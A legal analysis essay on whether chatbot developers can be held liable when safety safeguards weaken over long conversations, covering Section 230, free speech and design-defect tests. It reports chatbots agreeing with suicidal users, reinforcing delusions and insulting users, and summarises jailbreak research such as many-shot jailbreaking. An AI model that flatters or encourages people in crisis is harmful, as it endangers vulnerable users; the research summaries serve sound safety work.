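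On 14 November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on similar complaints in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. She criticised both sides for an "all or nothing" approach and examined the alleged defects one by one, including endless feeds, missing time limits, weak age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. Some of the product claims survived. Conway later wrote in *Garcia* that Gonzalez Rogers had found defects in how the platforms worked that were comparable to defects in tangible property and were not "akin to ideas, content, and free expression".

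Neither ruling binds Judge Ethan Schulman, who is hearing the ChatGPT cases. Kuhl is a fellow trial judge, and Gonzalez Rogers was applying the product liability law of New York and Georgia. Gonzalez Rogers's method better suits a claim that safeguards weaken, because a plaintiff can isolate one function and ask whether it works. If Schulman asks what ChatGPT is as a whole, OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it is a service rather than a product.

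The comparison with social media is imperfect because ChatGPT seems more like a product. Its replies come from a model that OpenAI built, tested and released in numbered versions, whereas a social media platform mainly connects people and carries what they post, which sounds like a service.

### *Bogard* and defects that depend on content

*Bogard v. TikTok Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is probably the most awkward precedent for plaintiffs. Parents and a foundation sued TikTok and Google over the tools that let users report harmful videos. They had reported videos they considered clear violations of the platforms' own rules, but the automated replies confirmed a violation in fewer than 5% of cases. They argued that this made the reporting tools defective.

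Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the case, let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint, and dismissed the case again after a hearing in July 2025. She accepted that a reporting tool could be a defective product in some circumstances. But she found that this alleged defect was not "content-agnostic", meaning that nobody could describe it without judging particular videos. Although the plaintiffs called the process a tool, their real objection was that the platforms had reached the wrong decisions.

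OpenAI could make the same argument about a safeguard, because a safeguard sorts acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, and a plaintiff who says it failed is objecting to the replies it let through. *Bogard* also weakens the argument that a jury could apply OpenAI's own standards, which is one of the plaintiffs' better answers to the objection about content. The parents in *Bogard* relied on the platforms' own guidelines and still lost.

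A claim against OpenAI differs in two useful ways. TikTok and Google had not agreed that their tools were reaching wrong decisions, whereas OpenAI acknowledged that late replies may go against its safeguards. The parents also never alleged that the tools worked for the first few reports and then got worse. A plaintiff who shows that ChatGPT answers the same message soundly at the start of a conversation and badly after several hundred turns has shown a change in how the product performs.

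An older case that DeMarchi cited may help plaintiffs more than her ruling required. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to extend product liability to the ideas in a book. But it remarked in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That description fits quite well with a safeguard that stops working in long conversations, though a passing remark does not bind other courts.

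AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists DeMarchi as the judge assigned to the case over Jonathan Gavalas's death. That makes *Bogard* an obvious precedent for Google's argument that the complaint is really about what Gemini wrote. However, the videos in *Bogard* came from other people, while Gemini wrote its own replies, and that difference matters even more under Section 230.

### Whose information is a chatbot's reply?

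Section 230 provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Congress passed it in 1996, after courts had held online services liable for posts they failed to remove because they had removed others. The Ninth Circuit divides the protection into three elements, and the defendant has to prove them all:

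1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. Someone else provided the information.

OpenAI should have little trouble with the first, since ChatGPT is an online service with hundreds of millions of users. The third is much harder. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one piece of text can have several providers. OpenAI would need to show that it had no real share in creating a reply, not just that other people contributed to it.

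Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* sets out the developers' probable argument that models work like "search engines or summarization tools", drawing on existing information to produce text. This is plausible for some replies. For example, if a user pastes in an article and asks for its first paragraph, the words in the reply are someone else's.

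A Section 230 defense, which requires that someone else provided the content, is much less plausible for the replies in these lawsuits than for replies that repeat a website's text. When ChatGPT agreed with Alice Carrier that calling a crisis line could "feel downright dangerous", no website had supplied that reply. Training text had shaped the model's parameters and Carrier's messages had prompted the reply, but the model composed the sentence. OpenAI had also trained the model in how to respond to people in crisis, and that training is meant to shape the part of the reply that the lawsuit is about.

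In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered content that a website and its users had both shaped. The website made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the website had helped develop this potentially discriminatory content, so Section 230 did not protect the website from claims over it. Section 230 still protected the website for comments that users wrote in an open text box. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer might be protected when the model repeats a user's paragraph, but not when the model adds its own encouragement.

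A September 2026 ruling is a typical application of Section 230. A federal judge in California dismissed, with permission to amend, a claim that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe although it contained scam apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Section 230 barred the claim. Other people had made those apps, whereas OpenAI alone made the model that wrote to Carrier.

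### Duties that have nothing to do with publishing

Even if a court decided that users and the people who wrote the training data had provided the replies, a plaintiff could still argue that the claim does not treat OpenAI as a publisher. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents alleged that users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording such speeds, and that Snap had designed the app negligently. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap's duty was to make a reasonably safe product, and it could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anyone's messages.

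Several claims about weakening safeguards pass the same test. OpenAI could train its models on more long conversations, test them over hundreds of turns or suggest that the user stop for the night, all without editing anything another person wrote. Some of these duties are even easier to reconcile with Section 230 for a chatbot than for social media. A social media platform can argue that a limit on scrolling interferes with publishing because it reduces how many of other people's posts the platform shows, whereas a limit on a conversation with ChatGPT mainly reduces how much ChatGPT writes.

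Section 230 is more likely to block a claim that OpenAI should have watched the user's messages more closely. In the Ninth Circuit, it bars a claim if the duty would oblige the defendant to "monitor third-party content". Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI's software scored their son's messages but no one acted on the scores. OpenAI could argue that his messages were third-party content and that the claim would require it to monitor them. The Raines could reply that OpenAI was not publishing the messages to anyone, so its failure to respond to them had nothing to do with publishing. The Raines' reading seems better, but a plaintiff can avoid the argument by focusing on the model's own replies.

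Courts elsewhere disagree about how much Section 230 covers. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware held that a feed selected by an algorithm is the platform's own expression, so Section 230 does not apply. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a split among three appeals courts that the Supreme Court has yet to resolve. If choosing which video to show is a company's own expression, generating a new sentence surely is too. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises defendants that recent rulings have narrowed these immunity defences but not eliminated them.

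OpenAI has not always relied on Section 230. *Walters v. OpenAI* was a Georgia defamation case about false statements that ChatGPT made about a radio host. Ballard Spahr (2024) describes OpenAI's motion to dismiss as relying on other grounds, including that the person who prompted ChatGPT knew the statements were false and that OpenAI's terms of use warned of such errors. OpenAI won on summary judgment in May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines reportedly includes Section 230 among its defences. Defendants often list every defence they might want later, so its inclusion doesn't show how much OpenAI expects it to help.

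### No immediate appeal

*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 10 August 2026, makes Section 230 less useful to defendants even when they have a fair argument. Meta and TikTok had appealed after Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss some of the social media claims against them. A losing party in federal court normally has to wait for the final judgment before appealing, with a narrow exception for rulings that meet three conditions. The ruling must settle a question conclusively, the question must be separate from the merits, and an appeal after the final judgment must come too late to protect the right at stake.

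Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, held that the refusal met none of these conditions, mainly because Section 230 provides "a defense to liability" and not a right to avoid being sued. A company can still raise a defence to liability on appeal after a trial, but a right to avoid the trial would be worthless by then. Meta pointed to the statute's statement that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, which Nguyen read as an ordinary rule that federal law overrides state law. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

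This matters a good deal for claims about a known weakness, because the plaintiffs need the developer's test results and emails. A developer that loses the Section 230 argument at the start of a federal case in California will usually have to hand over that evidence before it can appeal. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused when Meta asked. The limit on early appeals applies to federal cases such as *Gavalas* and *Lyons*, but not to the coordinated ChatGPT cases, where California's appeal courts can choose to review an important ruling early.

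### What *Garcia* left open about speech

Free speech may be the strongest of the three defences, because if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, it protects them from negligence claims too. A plaintiff who loses on "product" can still sue for negligence, and Section 230 applies poorly to text that a model generates. According to George Mason University, Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment prohibits tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech.

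Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, agreed with the company on one point, that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Similarly, a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a state law on behalf of the young men the law barred from buying its beer. The chatbot has no rights of its own because it is not a person.

Conway then asked whether the app's output was speech. The company compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that it matters how a chatbot resembles them. Games communicate ideas through characters and plot, and a platform makes choices about what to show. She said the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Barrett asked whether any person makes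 an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

Conway concluded that, so early in the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output counted as speech. She left the question open, although Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarises the ruling as deciding that the outputs are not protected speech. If the case had not settled, the company could have tried again with better arguments and more evidence.

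### Arguments about speech since *Garcia*

One argument against free-speech protection relies on "speech certainty", a requirement Hilbert attributes to the scholars Austin and Levy. Under it, words count as speech only if the speaker knows what they are when speaking, and nobody at the company knows which words the model will produce for a particular user. This seems too strict as a general test. A company that trains its chatbot to answer a certain question in a certain way has surely expressed something, even if the wording varies.

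A narrower version of this argument works better when safeguards weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI has said that replies late in such a conversation may go against its safeguards, so it can hardly present those replies as its chosen message. The more clearly a plaintiff shows that OpenAI did not want the reply, the weaker the claim that a jury would be punishing OpenAI for its opinions.

Developers can answer with the argument Conway allowed, that users have a right to receive the replies whatever the company intended. It fits best when adults want frank conversation about suicide, which some may find valuable. It is less persuasive when the user wanted accurate reassurance. Allan Brooks, for example, kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check, and he has sued because the answers were wrong.

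Relying on the user's right to listen also helps developers avoid a conflict between their defences, because that argument doesn't depend on who the speaker is. If OpenAI tells a court that ChatGPT's replies express OpenAI's own choices, it undermines its Section 230 defence, which requires that someone else provided them. *Anderson* was decided on this point. A defendant may raise inconsistent defences, but a judge who accepts one is likely to reject the other.

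Even if the replies are speech, the claim may still proceed. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that speech does not automatically receive constitutional protection, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. That comparison helps where a chatbot encouraged suicide, but much less where it only failed to mention a crisis line or agreed that a user had discovered a new kind of physics.

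Two older California decisions are closer to the facts. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its free speech defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. It distinguished *Weirum* because the station had urged its listeners to act in real time.

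A chatbot is more like the station than the record. It writes to one person, about that person's situation, while the danger is developing. OpenAI can still point out that ChatGPT did not set up a race, and that many of its alleged failures were agreement or silence rather than urging. But *McCollum* is a much weaker precedent when the product can detect, at least sometimes, that its user is suicidal.

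The most recent ruling on false statements by a chatbot doesn't settle whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects the company behind it. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over accusations allegedly made by Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that her 36-page decision relies on ordinary defamation precedents and leaves the novel AI questions for later. The article mentions neither defense. Defamation law is also an awkward guide to product liability, because it concerns speech directly and has its own free speech rules.

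In *Starbuck*, the plaintiff says the chatbot told him that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams declined to dismiss that theory before seeing evidence of what information the system has about its own programming. That may encourage other plaintiffs. Jacob Irwin, who attached ChatGPT's assessment of its failures to his complaint, could cite her decision.

### A failure rate and a particular sentence

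A falling success rate seems to be a fact about design. Suppose an expert sends a model 1,000 messages from people in crisis, first at the start of a conversation and then after 300 turns, and finds that the share of appropriate replies falls from 98% to 80% (the figures are invented). The expert has measured how the product performs in long conversations, as an engineer might test a brake under load, and the result doesn't depend on any single reply.

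The measurement still involves some judgement about content, because someone has to decide which replies are sound. The rate of sound replies may hardly change if the expert counts only open encouragement of suicide as a failure, but it may fall sharply if a sound reply must also mention a crisis line. Applying the same standard at both ends makes the comparison fair, but the choice of standard still isn't neutral. *Bogard* suggests that some judges will see that choice as a dispute about ideas.

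An individual claim is harder because a percentage can't prove it. The family has to show that particular replies, or the lack of better ones, contributed to a death. Hilbert writes that when a chatbot encourages a suicidal child "the speech is the harm", and that the law has no clear basis for separating product from speech in that situation. The Lyft case does not help, because the app would have distracted the driver just as much with different words on the screen. By contrast, Alice Carrier's mother would have no complaint about a ChatGPT reply if it had been kinder and more sensible.

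Courts have long treated some information as a product. In the 1980s they held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for crashes caused by wrong data, even though the charts could harm pilots only through the information they contained. In *Winter* the Ninth Circuit explained that such a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide in that case was more like a book about how to use a compass. ChatGPT resembles the book when it discusses the meaning of life, but it is closer to the compass when it is supposed to recognise a crisis and direct the user to help.

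A plaintiff is therefore better off basing the claim on the safeguard's failure than on what the chatbot said or the views it expressed. AI Law Wiki reports an allegation in *Gavalas* that Google's systems raised 38 flags for self-harm and violence on Jonathan Gavalas's account and that nobody intervened. A jury could treat the ignored flags as evidence of a bad design without objecting to anything Gemini wrote. It could do the same with a crisis referral that appears reliably for a month and then stops.

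This approach has a drawback, because the most shocking evidence in these cases is what the chatbots wrote. A judge could let jurors read those replies as evidence of how the safeguard performed, and tell them not to award damages for the ideas in the replies. Jurors may struggle to follow that instruction, and the developer would argue on appeal that they had not followed it. Kuhl still left a similar question to the jury in the K.G.M. case.

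If ChatGPT answered a user's first mentions of suicide with care and a referral, the plaintiff could use those replies in the chat log as the standard for the later ones. The jury would then only have to decide whether the safeguard still did in the last week what it had done in the first, without forming its own view of how a chatbot ought to talk about suicide.

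## Applying the risk-utility test and finding a safer design

A plaintiff who proves that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken has shown that the design is dangerous, but not necessarily that it is defective. Cars would kill fewer people if they couldn't go faster than 20 miles an hour, but no court treats every faster car as defective. Under the risk-utility test, the parties mostly argue about whether the developer could have made the product safer, and how much expense or lost usefulness that would have involved.

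### Who has to prove what

Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff therefore needs to propose a specific safer design, and a small improvement that the developer skipped won't be enough.

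California's rule, which comes from the state supreme court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), is friendlier to plaintiffs. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when co-workers, thinking the load was tipping, shouted at him to jump. He did, and a piece of lumber hit him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that reach the ground and steady the machine), seat belts and a roll bar. The jury found for the defendants by 10 votes to 2, but the supreme court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

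The court recognised both the consumer-expectations test, which covers any intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit. Under the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

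The court shifted the burden because feasibility and cost are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That seems even truer of a language model than of Barker's loader, because an engineer could inspect the loader, but only OpenAI has GPT-4o's training data and the results of its internal tests. The manufacturer bears the full burden of proof on this point, so it loses if the evidence leaves the jury undecided.

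Section 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove that there was a safer alternative design. That design must have been likely to prevent the harm, or to reduce the risk significantly, "without substantially impairing the product's utility", and it must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control. The requirement also applies to negligence suits, because Chapter 82 covers claims over defective products under any legal theory.

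A family in Texas would thus need an expert who can explain how to build a safer chatbot, and probably OpenAI's own documents. A family in California could start with the chat log and evidence that the design contributed to the death. That contribution is still hard to prove, but the family wouldn't have to propose a safer design.

### The product and a changed version of it

The plaintiff's alternative to ChatGPT is a slightly different chatbot that would also help people with their homework and tax forms. Under the risk-utility test, only the benefits that the change would remove count against that alternative. OpenAI can easily show that users get a great deal out of ChatGPT, but most of that benefit has little bearing on the test.

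New Jersey's model jury instructions make this explicit. Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), jurors decide whether the safety gained from the plaintiff's proposed change outweighs its costs and disadvantages, including "any diminished usefulness or diminished safety". The instructions quote the legal scholar David Owen, who calls this a "micro-balance". In Barker's case, the comparison was between loaders with and without outriggers, not between using a loader and carrying lumber up a ladder.

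Two limits protect developers. First, the change has to make the product safer overall, so it isn't enough that it would have saved one particular person. In Barker's case, for example, defense experts testified that seat belts would make the loader more dangerous because an operator might need to get out quickly. Second, a product can have several reasonably safe designs, and the manufacturer doesn't have to choose the best.

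New Jersey Courts also offer judges a broader version of the test, which lets jurors decide that a careful manufacturer would not have sold the product in that form at all. ChatGPT would probably pass that test. But the same instructions quote a state supreme court decision in which the court described weighing risk against utility as especially suitable for a product that works well in some circumstances and poses an unreasonable risk in others. A chatbot that is dependable for twenty messages and much less so after several hundred fits that description closely.

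Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write in *USA Trends and Developments* that courts are taking a similar approach to software, asking whether a particular feature works like a traditional component, safety mechanism or control system. A safeguard is easy to describe as a safety mechanism, which helps a plaintiff who can say how to improve it.

Comparing the product with a changed version of itself also rules out some proposals. Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article for plaintiffs' lawyers, presents a therapy chatbot called Therabot as a safer alternative. In a Dartmouth trial with 106 adults, symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety. The researchers concluded that Therabot still needs a clinician's oversight, and OpenAI could fairly reply that a specialised tool is a different product. A plaintiff would do better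 to propose changes that leave ChatGPT a general assistant.

### Session limits and fresh starts

Microsoft adopted the bluntest of these changes, a cap on conversation length, more than two years before Adam Raine died. Soon after its launch in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, insulted some users and professed love to at least one in long conversations. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day because, it said, very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation with an empty context.

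A cap like this costs almost nothing to build and was clearly feasible in 2025. Its effect on safety is less certain, because there is no good public measurement of Bing's replies before and after the cap. It evidently inconvenienced users, since Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June.

A five-turn limit would ruin ChatGPT for many purposes, but a plaintiff could propose a much higher one. Microsoft reported that only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages, so a cap of several hundred would interrupt few people. Those few would include programmers and novelists as well as people in distress. A cap also does little to reduce a user's total exposure, since the user can continue in a new chat. A daily limit would reduce total use, but would make ChatGPT less useful than a per-chat cap would.

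The software could instead periodically replace older messages with a short summary, without stopping the user. This should undo some of the degradation that comes from accumulated text, and it may even save money because the model has less text to process for each reply. But a poor summary could omit signs of danger or preserve a delusion, as ChatGPT's saved memories allegedly did in Jacob Irwin's case.

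OpenAI's answer in May 2026 was to keep separate notes about earlier signs of danger. The Raines could argue that something similar was possible much sooner. They allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded their son's age, and if it did, it could presumably also have recorded that he had talked about suicide. But storing a note is easier than getting a model to act on it sensibly, and OpenAI's results with a 2026 model don't show what GPT-4o would have done with such notes.

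### A second model, or a better one

A second model can check replies before the user sees them. Because it doesn't take part in the conversation, it can't drift out of character. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published about two months before Adam Raine's death, provides some of the best public figures on cost. Anthropic trained classifiers on written rules about forbidden and permitted content, then used them to screen both users' messages and Claude's replies. In a test with 10,000 attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous information, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

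This is good evidence that a developer could afford a checker by early 2025, but weaker evidence that the checker would have worked in the ChatGPT cases. Anthropic was looking for requests about weapons, where it is fairly clear what should be forbidden, while a reply that gently agrees with a despairing teenager may contain no forbidden content. The checker also needs enough of the conversation to detect what is happening, and OpenAI's software apparently lacked that context when it scored Adam Raine's last image.

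OpenAI's tools allegedly flagged many messages in both the Brooks and the Raine conversations, so detection may not have been the main problem. If OpenAI was already running such tools at the time, the alternative design is just a rule about what happens after a flag, and OpenAI has already paid most of the cost.

One possible rule is to pass the conversation to a more careful model. OpenAI introduced automatic routing between models with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in September it began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before replying. GPT-5 did considerably better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's October comparison, so moving a GPT-4o user in crisis to it would probably have helped. Computing costs would rise modestly if the system moved only a small share of conversations.

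Routing is harder to propose as a safer design in cases that predate its introduction. OpenAI had offered reasoning models since September 2024, so it could have routed conversations to one before Adam Raine's death, but a plaintiff would need evidence that those models handled a crisis better than GPT-4o did. Routing can also upset users. Some complained loudly in September 2025 when ChatGPT switched models without asking, and a lonely person attached to one model's manner might take the change badly.

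### What should follow a flag

Any design that reacts to signs of danger will also react to many people who are in no danger. Suppose 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (The 90% and 1% are assumptions.) Out of a million users, the detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 in crisis and 9,985 of the other 998,500. Only about 12% of those 11,335 flags are right.

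About seven in eight of the people flagged don't need help. Whether this matters depends on what the system does after flagging someone. If ChatGPT answers more carefully and mentions a crisis line, a false alarm is a minor annoyance. If it ends the conversation, someone may lose an afternoon's work, and a person who is in crisis may be cut off from the only conversation they were having.

The table compares the two responses for a million users over one week. All the dollar figures and death rates are invented. The cut-off is assumed to save two lives and cause one death for every million correct flags.

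| | More careful reply | Ending the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of each false alarm to the user | $0.10 | $5 |
| Assumed computing cost of each flag | $0.01 | $0 |
| Total cost | about $1,100 | about $50,000 |
| Assumed net deaths prevented per million correct flags | 1 | 1 |
| Value of deaths prevented, at $10 million each | $13,500 | $13,500 |

The careful reply's benefits are about twelve times its costs, while the cut-off's are just over a quarter of its costs. Readers who distrust the assumed death rates can instead calculate how many deaths each design must prevent to justify its costs. At these costs, the careful reply is worthwhile if it prevents one death per 12 million correct flags, but the cut-off has to prevent one per 270,000, after subtracting any deaths it causes. If ending conversations causes more deaths than it prevents, the cut-off is not worthwhile, however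 low its other costs are.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and the companies may not know them either, so the burden of proof could decide the case. In California, a developer that never measured what happens after a flag would have trouble proving that its design was worth the risk. In Texas, the plaintiff would have to supply the missing evidence.

The 12% figure would also rise in groups where crises are more common. If 2% of people in very long conversations were in crisis (another assumption), about 65% of the same detector's flags there would be correct. A developer that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations could therefore intervene where its flags are most reliable and its safety training is least reliable. A jury is also unlikely to see a user whose messages set off the detector twenty times a week as a probable false alarm.

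How often the detector runs matters just as much. The example assumes one decision per user per week. If the software instead made a decision on each message, with a 1% false-alarm rate per message and independent errors, a user in no danger who sent 50 messages would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. A sensible system would combine evidence over time before doing anything drastic.

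Handing flagged conversations to people would require a very large staff. With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the example would produce about nine million flags a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 38,000 people working full time. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy screened the flags first, about a million would remain, 92% of them correct, and 4,400 reviewers could handle them. But the system would then miss 285 of every 1,500 people in crisis instead of 150. The two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

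That team is large but not absurd for a company of OpenAI's size, and it could be smaller if reviewers saw only the most urgent cases. OpenAI already had people reviewing apparent threats to others in August 2025, so the basic arrangement was feasible by then. The main drawback of human review is the loss of privacy. Some people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because no human is listening, and they might stop if they knew a stranger could read the conversation. A plaintiff would need to show that human review is safer overall despite this effect.

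### Training on long conversations

Better training is the most attractive alternative on paper because it would interrupt no one. The developer pays for it once per model, and the safeguard then works without flags or reviewers. OpenAI's gains in autumn 2025 show that some improvement was feasible by then. A plaintiff would have to rely on experts and whatever evidence is in OpenAI's records to show that the same training was feasible for GPT-4o in 2024.

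Training alone may not solve the problem. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic filled a model's context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests. The more exchanges the context contained, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request at the end. Training the model to refuse such prompts only meant that the attack needed more examples. Screening and altering the prompt before the model processed it worked much better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

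These were deliberate attacks using hundreds of fake dialogues, which a grieving user wouldn't paste in. But the results suggest that a safeguard outside the model may hold up better in a long context than one inside it. A plaintiff who proposes only "better training" may therefore be choosing the alternative with the least certain effect.

More recent work from Anthropic supports a similar conclusion. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well,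 also helped.

A plaintiff could cite these results to argue that by May 2026 developers knew of training methods that carry over to new situations. A developer could cite them to answer that the obvious remedy, training on the very conversations that went wrong, may raise a test score without protecting anyone. Neither argument is conclusive, since the tests were not about suicide or long conversations. But the results do suggest that an expert who retrains a model to prove that a safer design existed should test it on conversations very different from the training examples.

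In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer accused of neglecting its safety training could quote this to show that the whole field finds the problem difficult. A plaintiff could also quote it, because a developer that expects its training to generalise poorly has more reason to add other safeguards.

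### A weakness that nobody can fix yet

A developer may know that its safety training weakens in long conversations and have no way to stop it. Manufacturers in that position rely on the state of the art, meaning roughly the best that anyone could have done at the time. But Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* lists four meanings that courts have given the term, including industry custom, official standards, and what is scientifically and technically feasible.

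The weakest version of the defence is an appeal to industry custom, because a whole industry can be careless. The defendants in Barker pointed out that no competing loader of similar height came with outriggers, though one competitor sold them as an option on a taller machine. If a chatbot developer argued that nobody limits conversation length, a plaintiff could cite Bing, which has done so.

Feasibility is a better argument, and its strength depends on the state. In New Jersey, a manufacturer has a complete defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. In Texas, feasibility is part of what the plaintiff must prove. In California, it is one factor among several. The Supreme Court of California allowed jurors to judge a design with hindsight, even if the manufacturer had taken reasonable care.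 Ausness found that most courts also treat the state of the art as one factor. He would prefer that plaintiffs have to prove their alternative was technologically and commercially feasible when the manufacturer sold the product, though he accepts that the alternative may be hypothetical.

Part of his reasoning is that liability can't speed up progress that a manufacturer doesn't control. Aircraft makers, for example, depended on advances in radio and radar. This reasoning applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they do much of the research on safety training themselves and decide how much to spend on it. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model can more plausibly argue that it depends on others' progress.

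A larger weakness of the defence in these cases is that the product is the whole chatbot, not just the trained model. Checking replies, refreshing the context and limiting sessions were all feasible in some form before April 2025, so a developer can win on feasibility only by showing that every proposed alternative was impractical or would have damaged the product too much. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that Lu and colleagues' activation capping was unproven in commercial chatbots.

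Courts will also have to choose the date for judging whether a safer design was feasible. Texas and New Jersey both use the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, which is easy to identify for a loader. GPT-4o never left OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI updated it repeatedly after launching it in May 2024. If the launch date counts, Anthropic's early 2025 results on classifiers came too late to prove feasibility by themselves. If each conversation counts as a new supply of the product, the results came early enough to be used in a case over a death that April. The second reading fits an online product better, because OpenAI could quickly add a safeguard for every user. It also means that an unchanged chatbot can become defective when safer designs become available.

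### What ordinary users expect of a long conversation

Plaintiffs could avoid most of this argument by using the consumer-expectations test, which doesn't require them to show an alternative design. Where that test applies, the manufacturer can't defend the design with expert evidence about its risks and benefits, so OpenAI's points about false alarms and interrupted users would be irrelevant.

Courts have become wary of the test for that reason. About half the states have eliminated or restricted it, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024). New Jersey's instructions reserve the test for obvious defects and give the example of a bicycle whose brakes don't hold when a rider would reasonably expect them to.

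The Supreme Court of California restricted the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car hit her Camaro and a front wheel collapsed towards her feet. The court held that drivers have no everyday knowledge of how a wheel bracket should behave in such a collision, so the jury should have weighed risks and benefits instead. It let her $1.65 million award stand because the mistake made no difference to the outcome. The consumer-expectations test applies only when a product falls below the "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions" of its ordinary users, as a car would if it exploded while idling at a stoplight.

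The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows the risk of relying on the consumer-expectations test alone. A two-year-old climbed into his mother's new Model X, started it and drove it into her. His mother, Mallory Harcourt, chose to argue only that consumers don't expect a toddler to be able to do that. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective but ended the case anyway, and the appeal court agreed. It reasoned that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so surprise alone can't prove a defect. It also noted that the Model X was "not a normal car" and had safety features that most drivers had never encountered.

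OpenAI could make much the same argument. ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, and few users know how a model's safeguards should perform after 500 messages. The same decision cites a case where a court refused to apply the test to a drug's rare side effect because consumers know little about how drugs work. A failure that develops over months is probably more like the side effect than the exploding car.

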